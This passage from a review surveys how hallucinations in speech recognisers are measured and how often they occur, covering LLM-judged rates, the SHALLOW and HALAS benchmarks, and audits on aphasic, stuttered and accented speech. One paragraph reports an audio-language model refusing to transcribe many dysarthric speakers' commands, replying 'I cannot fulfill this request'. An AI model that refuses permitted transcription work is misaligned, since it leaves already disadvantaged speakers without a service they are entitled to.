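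The settings do not transfer easily to other datasets. Frieske and Shi chose the thresholds by looking at the errors in their own data. Noise that provoked hallucinations on clean audiobooks was too weak to do so on Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection that is already noisy. The 30% threshold also excludes short hallucinations. If a recogniser adds three words to an otherwise perfect transcript of 20 words, the WER is 15%, which falls below the threshold.

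### An LLM compares the two texts

Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, replaced the thresholds with an LLM judge. GPT-4o mini receives the reference transcript and the recogniser's output, and labels the pair as a hallucination error, a non-hallucination error or no error. The hallucination error rate (HER) is

$$\text{HER} = \frac{\text{segments labelled as hallucination errors}}{\text{all segments}}$$

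The judge is instructed to count fabricated content, invented context and significant contradictions as hallucinations. Sound-alike words, grammatical mistakes, omissions and meaningless repetition count as other errors. A change of wording that keeps the meaning, such as "shop" for "store", is not counted as an error.

The team tested 20 recognisers, sampling 1,000 segments from each collection of recordings. The table gives some of the results for Whisper large-v3.

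| Recordings | WER | HER |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Mock medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Supreme Court proceedings | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Simulated air traffic control | 65.3% | 17.6% |
| Audio altered to mislead recognisers | 33.3% | 49.8% |

The medical and court recordings have almost the same WER, but the court recordings have more than three times the HER. Formatting inflates the WER for the air traffic recordings, because writing "23" for "two three" counts as an error even though the number is correct.

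A less accurate recogniser can also have a lower HER. On conversational clips from YouTube, HuBERT, an encoder-only model, had a WER of 21.3% and an HER of 2.4%, while Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 15.5% and an HER of 7.9%. On the altered audio, however, HuBERT's HER was 100%. Under the judge's instructions, a hallucination need not be fluent, so unreadable output can count towards HER.

Atwany and colleagues also studied distribution shift, the difference between one kind of recording and another. They took LibriSpeech as the starting point and compared a recogniser's internal signals on it with those on each other collection:

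$$\text{CMD} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\lVert \mathbb{E}[h_l^{s}] - \mathbb{E}[h_l^{t}]\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here *L* is the number of layers in the model, and the two terms inside the bars are the average signals at layer *l* for LibriSpeech and for the other collection. HER rose further above its LibriSpeech level as this distance increased, with a correlation of 0.91. WER also rose with distance, but the correlation was slightly weaker. Each collection supplies only one point, so the correlation is based on few observations. It also cannot show whether accent, noise or vocabulary caused the increase.

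To check GPT-4o mini as a judge, the team collected two human labels for each of 500 outputs. The human annotators agreed with each other 71% of the time. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time and with another LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 78% of the time, so high agreement between LLM judges is not enough to validate them.

The sample was also unusual because it contained only outputs with a WER above 60%, and the team had created 50 artificial hallucinations by shuffling outputs. The check therefore provides little evidence of the judge's accuracy on a transcript with one dangerous mistake, a case where HER should be most useful.

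The comparison with Frieske and Shi's thresholds is harder to interpret. Atwany and colleagues report an agreement of 0.00 between those thresholds and a human annotator. If that is the share of identical labels, the labels differed on every output. But in one of the team's own examples, where "hungry action hippos fruit" was transcribed as "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", the thresholds and the annotator both gave the label "no hallucination". The thresholds may well perform badly, but the score of 0.00 still needs to be explained.

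The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the rate. Whisper large-v3's HER on the same transcripts of the YouTube clips rose from 7.9% to 13.4% with a second prompt that splits the errors into five categories.

*Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (2026) defines HER differently, as the number of output words that align with no reference word, divided by the length of either the reference or the output. If a speaker says "o my god" and the recogniser writes "thank you", the alignment pairs both output words with reference words as substitutions, so this version of HER is zero even though the transcript is entirely invented.

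### SHALLOW's four scores

SHALLOW, a benchmark by Koudounas and colleagues, gives each transcript four scores instead of a yes-or-no label. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The results below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

The lexical score, LF, is a weighted count of word errors:

$$\text{LF} = 0.5\,r_i + 0.3\,r_s + 0.2\,r_d$$

Here *r_i* is the number of inserted words divided by the length of the output, and *r_s* and *r_d* are the numbers of substituted and deleted words divided by the length of the reference. Insertions have the largest weight because they usually have the least basis in the audio. LF is 1 if the whole output consists of insertions, as when a recogniser outputs a sentence for silent audio, unless the words are fillers such as "um".

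The phonetic score, PF, first converts both texts to Metaphone codes, which represent roughly how words sound. It then averages three distances:

$$\text{PF} = \frac{H + L + (1-JW)}{3}$$

*H* is the share of positions at which the codes have different characters, *L* is the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer code, and *JW* is a similarity measure that gives extra weight to matching beginnings. Koudounas and colleagues call this dimension "phonetic fabrications", which they describe as similar-sounding wrong words, but a high score means the texts sound different, and "cat" for "cut" scores 0.

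*H* is also too high when a sound is missing, because every later sound shifts by one position. When "I cleaned the kitchen" becomes "I leaned the kitchen", *L* is only 8 but *H* is 83, which brings the phonetic score to 31.

The morphological score, ME, measures changes in grammar:

$$\text{ME} = 0.4\,SD + 0.6\,GE, \qquad GE = \frac{0.4E_{gr}+0.3E_{sp}+0.3E_{pu}}{\text{number of words}}$$

*SD* is the share of grammatical links, such as the link between a verb and its subject, that the two texts do not have in common. The three *E* terms are the numbers of grammar, spelling and punctuation errors in the output.

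The semantic score, SE, combines a local part with a global one:

$$\text{SE} = \tfrac14 LS + \tfrac34 GS$$

$$LS = 0.5(1-C_1)+0.3(1-C_2)+0.2(1-C_3)$$

*C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ measure how well single words, pairs and triples in the output match the reference in meaning. The global part compares whole sentences using a semantic distance, *SDist*, and a semantic coherence, *SC*. Coherence is a word-by-word similarity score multiplied by 1 if a language model classifies the output as following from the reference, by 0.5 if the relation is neutral, and by 0 if the two contradict each other. A contradiction alone therefore adds 37.5 points to the semantic score.

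### A sign error in the semantic formula

The main text of the SHALLOW paper gives the global part as

$$GS = \frac{(1-SDist)+(1-SC)}{2}$$

This can't be right if *SDist* is a distance, because a more distant output would then get a lower error score. A perfect transcript, with a distance of 0 and a coherence of 1, would get a global error of 0.5. The formula makes sense with *SDist* in place of 1 − *SDist*:

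$$GS = \frac{SDist+(1-SC)}{2}$$

The appendix gives the components for three artificial examples, which makes it possible to test both versions.

| Reference and output | SE, formula as printed | SE, corrected formula | SE, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The big house is old" / "The small house is new" | 56 | 67 | 67 |
| "He played video games" / "He fought sports" | 62 | 78 | 77 |
| "I picked a red flower" / "I picked a dead flower" | 56 | 49 | 46 |

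The corrected formula reproduces the first published score and comes within a point of the second. For the flower, it is three points off, which rounding does not explain, but the printed formula is ten points off. The published scores therefore almost certainly come from the corrected formula, and the mistake is in the paper's text rather than its results. Anyone who implements the metric from the printed formula will get different scores.

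### What SHALLOW found

Koudounas and colleagues ran 12 recognisers on ten collections of English speech, including audiobooks, dinner parties, accented speech and children talking to a virtual science tutor. The table gives each model's average.

| Recogniser | Design | WER | Lexical | Phonetic | Morphological | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | LLM-based | 12.07% | 6.18 | 17.94 | 11.22 | 14.37 |
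| Parakeet | Transducer | 12.54% | 5.38 | 15.33 | 10.59 | 13.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | LLM-based | 12.76% | 5.17 | 16.25 | 10.56 | 12.71 |
| Kimi-Audio | LLM-based | 13.53% | 6.92 | 20.45 | 12.30 | 15.48 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Encoder-decoder | 14.20% | 6.74 | 17.75 | 11.13 | 14.74 |
| Canary | Encoder-decoder | 14.26% | 5.43 | 16.14 | 11.05 | 14.98 |
| Granite-Speech | LLM-based | 15.21% | 5.56 | 15.80 | 10.13 | 13.56 |
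| Whisper large-v2 | Encoder-decoder | 19.12% | 8.08 | 20.38 | 13.15 | 17.37 |
| Qwen2-Audio | LLM-based | 21.99% | 7.13 | 21.82 | 13.77 | 19.55 |
| MMS | Encoder-only | 27.45% | 11.03 | 26.94 | 23.54 | 26.11 |
| HuBERT | Encoder-only | 40.94% | 14.56 | 35.56 | 27.55 | 35.30 |
| SALMONN | LLM-based | 99.92% | 13.59 | 27.90 | 16.54 | 23.23 |

Phi-4-Multimodal has the lowest WER but does not have the lowest score on any of the four dimensions. Whisper large-v3 and Canary have nearly equal WERs, but Canary's lexical score is about a fifth lower. A WER of 591% on one collection, recordings of TED talks, distorts SALMONN's average. In one case, the model replaced a speaker's words with a radio programme about marijuana and the brain. Without the TED talks, its average WER would be about 45%.

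### Invention or error in general?

SHALLOW is a benchmark for hallucinations, but its scores mostly measure error in general. The examples below come from the paper.

| Reference | Output | Change | WER | Lexical | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are playing chess outside | They are playing chess outside with magical stones | Three invented words | 60% | 19 | 29 |
| They joined us for dinner | They came over to eat with us | Paraphrase | 120% | 38 | 17 |
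| i cant breathe | i can not breathe | Different spelling | 67% | 23 | 11 |
| i can not rotate my neck | i can rotate my neck | One lost word | 17% | 3 | 61 |

The magical stones are the clearest invention, but the paraphrase has twice their lexical score, and even the harmless respelling has a higher one. The lost "not" has by far the highest semantic score, though the recogniser added nothing. The semantic score is useful for finding changes of meaning, but it doesn't show whether the recogniser invented words, misheard them or left them out.

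The lexical score is close to a reweighted WER. On 1,050 artificial pairs, which GPT-4o wrote and the researchers reviewed, its rank correlation with WER was 0.98, compared with only 0.15 for the semantic score, but these pairs were designed to separate the kinds of error. On real recordings with a WER below 30%, all four scores correlated with WER at 0.68 or higher. The 12 recognisers also rank in much the same order by semantic score as by WER, with a correlation of 0.85 calculated from the averages above.

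HuBERT has the worst average on all four SHALLOW scores, and its lexical score is higher than that of SALMONN, which invented a radio programme. Yet HuBERT had the lowest HER of all the models Atwany and colleagues listed on three of their collections. An encoder-only model that misspells words does badly on SHALLOW even if it invents little.

SHALLOW's semantic score can still form part of a hallucination test. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, needed labels for a large number of transcripts, so they counted a transcript as hallucinated if

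$$\text{WER} + \text{SE} > 0.7$$

They chose the threshold using 1,950 transcripts of European Parliament speeches, 142 of which human annotators had marked as hallucinated. In cross-validation, 97.9% of the transcripts the rule flagged were hallucinations, but it found only 44.3% of the hallucinations. They accepted the misses because they wanted clean examples for training a detector.

This rule therefore probably underestimates the hallucination rate. It labelled 1.1% of Qwen2-Audio's transcripts of English parliamentary speech as hallucinated, and 20.6% of its transcripts of CALLHOME, a noisier set of conversations. If the rule misses the same share of hallucinations on the test recordings as it did on the annotated ones, the rate for parliamentary speech should be more than twice as high.

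### People listen and mark the words

The methods so far compare one text with another, but for *HALAS*, published in June 2026, human annotators listened to the recordings and marked any part of the output that had "no phonetic correspondence with the content of the audio signal". Their instructions included examples showing how hallucinations differ from mishearings.

The recordings are earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors, and the speakers come from 27 countries. The team ran seven recognisers on 57,390 segments and looked for the segments on which the recognisers disagreed most. To measure disagreement, it treated one recogniser's output as the reference for another's, calculated the WER for every pair and took the average. It removed repeated phrases first so that loops would not dominate the scores. Annotators then started with the segments that had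 the most disagreement and excluded any with no speech, overlapping speakers or mostly foreign speech, which left 3,611 segments.

Two of the ten professional annotators marked each segment independently, and a third settled disagreements. They judged the output against the audio, not against the transcripts supplied with the calls, which often contained mistakes. The two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

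$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. If both annotators marked 31% of outputs, roughly the average rate in *HALAS*, they would agree on 57% of outputs by chance. A kappa of 0.87 would then mean they agreed on about 94%.

The table gives the share of segments with a hallucination, the WER on the same segments, and the share of each recogniser's hallucinations accounted for by its ten most common phrases.

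| Recogniser | Hallucination rate | WER | Ten commonest phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 41.1% | 48% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 31.5% | 59% |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 29.4% | 37.3% | 66% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 110.5% | 34% |
| Canary-1B | 33.6% | 48.5% | 44% |
| Parakeet-TDT v2 | 33.7% | 42.9% | 83% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 74.2% | 53% |

(The published count for Whisper large-v2, 1,518 segments, works out at 42.0% rather than 43.8%.)

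Parakeet and CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper large-v2, have similar WERs, but Parakeet hallucinated in one and a half times as many segments. WER is also a poor guide to whether a single segment contains a hallucination. The WERs of hallucinated and clean outputs overlap over most of the range, and some hallucinations occurred in segments with a WER as low as 6.25%, or one error in 16 words. WER separates the two groups reliably only when the invented text is very long. Even software trained on *HALAS* to find hallucinations missed about four in ten of those produced by Whisper large-v3.

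The team picked the segments for their difficulty, so these rates don't show how often hallucinations occur in ordinary use. Whisper large-v3 hallucinated in 858 of the annotated earnings-call segments, so its rate across all 57,390 segments is at least about 1.5%. It could be higher, because nobody annotated the rest. The selection could also miss a hallucination that all seven recognisers shared, because identical outputs count as agreement.

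Different recognisers can hallucinate the same phrases. Thirteen phrases appeared in every recogniser's list of hallucinations, including "thank you", "okay", "you know", "yeah", "ahead" and "question". Barański and colleagues had found similar stock phrases when Whisper transcribed everyday noises. *HALAS* extends the finding to real speech and to recognisers outside the Whisper family.

The rate counts an extra "yeah" the same as an invented sentence. To estimate severity, *HALAS* used GPT-4o mini to classify each hallucination five times and took the majority label. More than a quarter of the hallucinations from Parakeet, CrisperWhisper and Whisper large-v3 were labeled severe, meaning that they contradicted or altered the meaning. For the two Canary models and Whisper large-v2, the share was above 38%. Most of the rest were labeled minor. These labels come from a single LLM, and the high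 agreement across its five attempts shows that it was consistent but not that it was accurate.

### Four transcripts under each definition

Four real errors show how far the definitions diverge:

- Phi-4-Multimodal wrote "is my cat infected or just healing" when a patient had asked about a "cut".
- Phi-4-Multimodal lost the "not" in "I can not rotate my neck".
- Whisper large-v3 wrote "thank you" for "ripped ocean jumper" in one test and for "o my god" in another.
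- SALMONN repeated "because we have been" over and over when a child had said "because we are because we are learning about".

The entries for *HALAS* and HER come from applying the published instructions to these transcripts, except for the HER label for "ripped ocean jumper", which Atwany and colleagues report. The SHALLOW scores for "thank you" come from "o my god".

| | "Cat" for "cut" | Lost "not" | "Thank you" | Loop |
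|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 14% | 17% | 100% | 2,450% |
| Frieske and Shi | No | No | No | No |
| HER | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| SHALLOW, lexical | 4 | 3 | 27 | 63 |
| SHALLOW, semantic | 56 | 61 | 67 | 34 |
| Waldendorf and colleagues | Yes (0.71) | Yes (0.77) | Yes (1.67) | Yes (24.84) |
| *HALAS* | No | No | Yes | Looping |

Frieske and Shi's thresholds, as Atwany and colleagues applied them, did not flag "Thank you" as a hallucination, although nothing in the audio resembles it. This may be because a two-word output gives little basis for judging fluency.

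HER's instructions conflict on "cat" and on the lost "not". Under them, sound-alike words and omissions are not hallucinations, but significant changes of meaning are. "Cat" is a sound-alike word and the lost "not" is an omission, but both also change the meaning significantly. The judge has to decide which rule prevails, so two LLMs could follow the same instructions and give different labels.

Loops cause a similar problem. Frieske and Shi class them as oscillations, and HER's instructions exclude repetition that conveys no meaning, but the phrase SALMONN repeated was meaningful. In a comparable case, a recogniser turned a sentence about a music album into "the oldest, the oldest, the oldest", and both the LLM judge and a human annotator labelled the output a hallucination. *HALAS* has one tag for looping and another for looping on words that were never spoken. Its published counts suggest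 that the headline rates include both kinds, although loops occurred in only 1.1% of outputs on average.

Waldendorf and colleagues' rule flags all four. It also flags the harmless dinner paraphrase, which scores 1.37. They set the threshold using parliamentary speeches, and in a seven-word sentence one wrong word adds 0.14 to the total. The "cat" error only just exceeds the threshold, and the same mistake in a longer sentence would probably not be flagged.

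HER and *HALAS* also disagree about the paraphrase, but in the opposite direction. Under HER's instructions, it is not an error because the meaning survives. Under the *HALAS* definition, "came over to eat with" should count as hallucinated because it sounds nothing like "joined us for dinner". A court reporter would need the stricter *HALAS* rule, while someone who wants the gist of a meeting might prefer HER's.

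Whether the lost "not" counts as a hallucination also depends on the unit an evaluator checks. Every word in "I can rotate my neck" was in the recording, so an evaluator checking individual words would find nothing invented. If the evaluator split the transcript into claims, as in tests of written answers, its only claim would be false. The error could mislead a doctor either way, so a low hallucination rate under the *HALAS* definition is not enough to show that a recogniser is safe for medical notes.

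## How often do speech recognisers invent words in real recordings, and who is affected?

Many of the rates so far came from audio that researchers had chosen or altered to cause errors. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper on recorded interviews without selecting the ones it got wrong. The researchers ran OpenAI's online version in April and May 2023, so their main figures describe a system more than three years old.

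The interviews come from AphasiaBank, a research collection run from Carnegie Mellon University. Aphasia is a language disorder, often following a stroke, that makes it harder for people to express themselves. The sample had 437 speakers, with and without aphasia, who retold fairy tales, described pictures or talked about their lives. The team cut nearly 40 hours of their speech into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, averaging 10 seconds.

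### Running the same audio twice

The team looked for invented text by comparing runs, because invented text often changes from one run to the next, while text based on the sound usually stays the same. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". In both April and May, Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter." In April it continued with "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and in May with an instruction to dip something in egg wash.

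Software flagged a segment if its two transcripts differed by several tokens and Whisper had produced more tokens than the reference transcript. The researchers checked the flagged segments by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187, or 1.4% of all segments.

That is the share of segments that had a hallucination at least once in two attempts. The 187 segments had 374 transcripts, of which 312 contained a hallucination, so 125 segments failed both times and 62 failed once. Transcribing all the audio once would therefore have produced hallucinations in about 1.2% of segments, or roughly four segments per hour of audio.

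The true rate was probably higher. The software did not flag words that Whisper invented in both runs, which could easily happen with stock phrases such as "thank you". Barański and colleagues found that such phrases were very common when Whisper transcribed noise. The software also skipped inventions that replaced speech without making the transcript longer than the reference. The team left out text in other languages because checking whether the speaker had switched language would have taken too much work.

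### What the invented text contained

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 hallucinated transcripts to be harmful. Violent, sexual or stereotyping content appeared in 19%, false associations such as invented names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false authority such as made-up web addresses in 8%, with some transcripts in more than one group. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that "he killed a number of people".

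These categories are broad. "Thank you for watching!" counts as false authority, and "That's my daughter", added to a story about a cat in a tree, counts as a false relationship. Either could mislead a reader, but neither is as serious as an invented killing. The 38% is a judgement about what the text could do, as the study did not look for people harmed by a transcript. It is also a share of hallucinated transcripts only; about 0.45% of all transcripts from the two runs, or one in 220, were harmful by this standard.

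### The retest and the rival services

In December 2023, the team ran the 187 segments through Whisper again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations. Chance cannot explain such a large fall, since two-thirds of the segments had produced hallucinations in both spring runs. The researchers think OpenAI's updates in late November were the likely cause.

But retesting old failures cannot detect new ones, so the team also reran a random sample of 250 segments. They found one hallucination that had not appeared in the spring, an invented sentence about someone called Dorothy Maxwell. With one case in 250, the true rate of new hallucinations could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2%, so the sample is too small to show how much the overall rate had fallen.

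Koenecke and colleagues ran the same 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI and found no comparable hallucinations. They concluded that hallucination was, at the time, a problem specific to OpenAI. However, the comparison favoured the other services because it used only segments on which Whisper had already hallucinated. A service that hallucinated only on different segments would still have had a perfect score. A fair test would have searched all 13,140 segments for each service's hallucinations.

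The conclusion does not extend to today's recognisers in general. *HALAS* found hallucinations in all seven recognisers it tested, including three from Nvidia, although it used deliberately difficult segments.

### Did speakers with aphasia have more hallucinations?

Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.019). It remained when speakers with similar characteristics, such as age, gender and education, were compared (1.8% against 1.1%).

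However, segments from speakers with aphasia averaged 15.5 seconds and 12 words, while those from the control group averaged 7.8 seconds and 16 words. These averages make it possible to calculate the rate in other ways.

| Segments with a hallucination in either run | Aphasia | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all segments | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Per 1,000 words spoken | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Per hour of audio | 4.0 | 5.6 |

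Transcripts of people with aphasia had nearly twice as many hallucinations per word as those of the control group, but fewer per hour of audio. The rate per word is a better guide to the risk in transcribing a given message, because people with aphasia often need more time to say the same thing.

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses contributed to the hallucinations, since Whisper often invents text when nobody is speaking. Non-speech audio made up 41% of the recordings in the aphasia group and 15% in the control group. Within each group, though, segments with hallucinations had only slightly more non-speech audio than those without (42.4% versus 40.6% for aphasia, 16.2% versus 15.4% for controls).

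The team's statistical analyses disagree about how much pauses explain. In the published model, a larger share of non-speech audio and a larger number of words both made a hallucination significantly more likely, while aphasia itself had only a marginal effect. But in an appendix to their preprint, Koenecke and colleagues compared segments that also had similar pauses and speaking speeds, and a clear gap remained, of about 2% against 0.6%. (The preprint gives these figures as 0.02% and 0.006%, which cannot be right, because 0.02% of the 2,352 segments is less than one segment.)

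### The 2026 audit

The same five researchers used AphasiaBank again for a larger comparison of six commercial services, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026). They published it in June 2026 but collected the transcripts in October 2023, before the updates that preceded the December retest, so the results do not describe current services. Google, for example, has since released two newer versions of its Chirp recogniser.

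The audit measured ordinary error and hallucination separately. The error rates below give longer segments more weight.

| Service | WER, control | WER, aphasia | Confirmed hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | 6% | 12% | None found |
| Google Chirp | 7% | 13% | None found |
| OpenAI Whisper | 6% | 14% | 56 |
| Amazon | 8% | 16% | None found |
| AssemblyAI | 8% | 17% | None found |
| Microsoft | 9% | 17% | None found |

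All six services made about twice as many word errors for speakers with aphasia as for speakers without it. The average word error rate ranged from 11.7% for anomic aphasia, a mild form in which speech stays fluent, to 30.5% for global aphasia, the most severe. Whisper was the only service with confirmed hallucinations, a difference that can't be seen from its word error rate. But the team searched Whisper's transcripts more systematically and only spot-checked those of the other five services, so it may have missed hallucinations in them.

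Mei and colleagues used automatic scores to pick out the 1,198 most suspicious of 6,185 Whisper transcripts, then reviewed those by hand. They found 56 hallucinations, or 0.9% of all segments. They call this a lower bound because they didn't check the other transcripts in the same way, and they consider it comparable to the earlier result.

The two rates are less similar than they look. Of the 56 transcripts, 35 contained invented text in a language other than English, which *Careless Whisper* did not count. Excluding those 35 lowers the audit's rate to 0.3%. The audit's segments were also much longer, averaging about 48 seconds, because each contained everything a speaker said between two of the interviewer's turns. The audit found about 0.7 hallucinated transcripts per hour of audio, compared with nearly four in a single run of *Careless Whisper*. Whisper may have improved between May and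 October 2023, or the audit may have missed more hallucinations.

Of the 56 hallucinations, 53 occurred in transcripts of speakers with aphasia, a rate of 1.2% compared with 0.2% for the control group. This gap is much wider than in *Careless Whisper*, but the selection method may have exaggerated it. Segments averaged 27 words in the aphasia group and 100 in the control group. Ten invented words would greatly worsen the automatic scores of a 27-word segment but could go unnoticed in a 100-word one.

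In February 2024, the team also altered 241 recordings in seven ways and ran the originals and altered versions through Whisper. Of the 1,928 transcripts, 150 (7.8%) contained hallucinations. The rate rose significantly when the researchers added white noise or loud everyday noise throughout a recording, or cut the recording off in mid-sentence. After a cut, Whisper often added a word or two to continue the sentence. Of the 150 transcripts with hallucinations, 85 came from speakers with aphasia and 65 from controls, but the difference was not significant for any single alteration.

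### Stuttered speech

In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025) tested two versions of Whisper on three-second clips from podcasts with people who stutter. Both researchers stutter, and Sridhar transcribed more than 2,600 clips by hand. They flagged possible hallucinations by running each clip twice and by looking for transcripts with more than four added words, then reviewed the flagged clips.

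| | Fluent clips | Stuttered clips | Clips with repeated sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, Whisper large-v2 | 3.3% | 14% | 22.6% |
| Hallucinations, Whisper large-v3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| WER, large-v2 | 23% | 49% | – |
| WER, large-v3 | 23% | 42% | – |

Between the two versions, the hallucination rate on stuttered clips fell by about four-fifths, but the word error rate, measured against reference transcripts that leave out the stuttering, fell by only a seventh. A recogniser can evidently hallucinate much less while still making nearly as many word errors.

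Part of the fall in hallucinations could come from the method. If large-v3 repeated its output across the two runs more often than large-v2 did, comparing the runs would catch fewer of its invented words. The researchers also note that large-v3 often added just a word or two to complete a sentence. Mei and colleagues saw something similar when they cut off recordings, so the three-second limit may have caused some of these additions.

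Some of the invented text was insulting. When one speaker stuttered on the word "earth", large-v3 wrote "oink" six times. Sridhar and Wu describe such output as a type of harm that *Careless Whisper* had not identified. They ran large-v2 through OpenAI's service in August and October 2024, so the late-2023 updates had not solved the problem for people who stutter.

### Accented speech

When Ginjala and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3 on recordings without added noise or gaps, it inserted 9.6 extra words per 100 words of reference transcript for speakers with Indian accents, compared with about 1.0 for US accents and 0.5 for Canadian accents. The five LLM-based recognisers all inserted fewer than 3.1 for the Indian-accented speakers.

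Large-v3 inserted 495 words in 511 Indian-accented recordings. Of these, 43% were in repetition loops and 48% were mainly small grammatical words. Only 9.3%, or about 46 words, were inventions that changed the meaning, as in the sentence about sea monkeys. Because a single loop can contain many words, a per-word rate does not measure how many speakers had a faulty transcript.

The medium-sized Whisper model did better for this group than large-v3, the newest of the three in the study. It inserted only 1.5 words per 100 and had a word error rate of 13.2%, against 19.0% for large-v3. Large-v3 misheard fewer words, but its insertions more than offset that gain.

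Recording conditions can also change which group has the most errors. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a long silence into each recording, large-v3's word error rate rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers from England but fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for speakers with Indian accents. They suggest the rate fell because the silence interrupted whatever had been triggering the hallucinations.

They also found that Black American speakers had the highest word error rate of any ethnic group with all nine recognisers. With Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the rate was 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. These rates include every type of error, so they do not show that the recogniser invented more words for Black speakers.

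### Children, dementia and impaired speech

For other groups, researchers have often measured only total error. For comparison, *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports a word error rate for the best current recognisers of around 2% for people reading aloud and 5% to 12% for spontaneous speech.

*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found an average error rate of about 32% for adults with dementia and 12% for cognitively normal adults. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) found error rates of 5% to 24% for Dutch children recorded in near silence, but 70% to 111% on a noisier collection in which the children also made more reading mistakes. Both papers' rates count invented and misheard words together.

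*Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme figures. For children with a cleft lip and palate, the word error rate was 170% for Nvidia's Parakeet, 297% for Whisper large-v3 and 668% for Nvidia's Canary. The researchers attribute the highest rates mainly to hallucination, but they did not count hallucinations. Rates this far above 100% do require many inserted words relative to the number spoken, but many of the recordings contained a single word or syllable. If a child says one word and the recogniser writes three wrong ones, the rate is 300%.

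Recordings made around small children can contain long stretches without speech. According to *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), Whisper tends to invent speech in those stretches when researchers run it on full recordings.

An LLM-based model can also answer a speaker instead of transcribing them. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested models on dysarthric speech, which is slurred or weak because the speaker has trouble controlling their speech muscles. When the prompt included clinical information about the speaker, Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of the recordings, up from 2.4% without it. It treated short commands meant for a digital assistant as requests to itself and wrote replies such as "I cannot fulfill this request". These replies add many words the speaker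 never said, but a reader would recognise them as failures far more easily than an invented sentence that the speaker could plausibly have said.

### The press reports of 2024

An Associated Press investigation reported much higher figures in October 2024. For *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, before he tried to improve the model. An engineer found them in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and another developer found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, which the article cites.

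These figures do not necessarily conflict with the 1.2% from the controlled study, because a transcript of a meeting is far longer than a 10-second segment. If each segment has a 1.2% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that a transcript of *n* segments contains at least one is

$$1-(1-0.012)^n$$

This gives about 30% for five minutes of audio, 80% for 22 minutes and 99% for an hour. The Michigan figure is therefore roughly what we would expect from Whisper in 2023 if the meetings lasted a little over 20 minutes. Hallucinations tend to cluster in difficult passages, which would lower these percentages. Background noise or long pauses could raise them.

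The article does not give the lengths of the transcripts or each person's definition of hallucination, and the people interviewed may have been more likely than other users to have run into the problem. Their counts therefore cannot be used to estimate a rate for ordinary users or to rank Whisper against its rivals, although several engineers said they had never seen another tool hallucinate as much. The reports do show that people were finding invented text in long transcripts from their own work, where no researcher had chosen the recordings for a test. This mattered because hospitals had already begun using Whisper-based tools to write medical notes.

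OpenAI told the Associated Press that it continually studies how to reduce hallucinations and uses feedback when it updates its models. It had also advised against using Whisper for decisions where errors could have serious consequences.

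## What happens when one system both listens and writes?

An audio-language model is a language model that takes audio as input and can transcribe it or answer questions about it. It can misreport the recording, as a speech recogniser does, and it can add false facts about the subject, as a chatbot does. For example, when asked about a recording of a solo piano, the model might reply that the violinist is playing a sonata that won a Grammy award in 1998. An evaluator has to listen to the recording to find that there is no violin, and consult outside sources to find out whether the piece won the award.

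AI medical scribes also combine the two jobs. They transcribe a consultation and then write a clinical note from it, so an error can begin at either stage.

### Correct answers and grounded answers

Many tests of audio-language models ask questions with a fixed answer and count any other reply as a hallucination. Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) object in *MISHAP-Bench* that a correct answer can still contain invented detail, and that a reply can differ from the expected answer without inventing anything. They instead ask whether an answer is grounded, meaning that the relevant evidence supports it.

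Suppose that a dog barks once in a recording and the question is "Does a dog bark?"

| Answer | Correct? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes, a German shepherd barks at the postman." | Yes | No |
| "I can't tell." | No | Yes |
| "No, that is a fox." | No | No |

A test that checks only for "yes" or "no" would pass the second answer, although nothing in the recording indicates a postman, and fail the third, which contains nothing made up.

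### Seven ways to invite a hallucination

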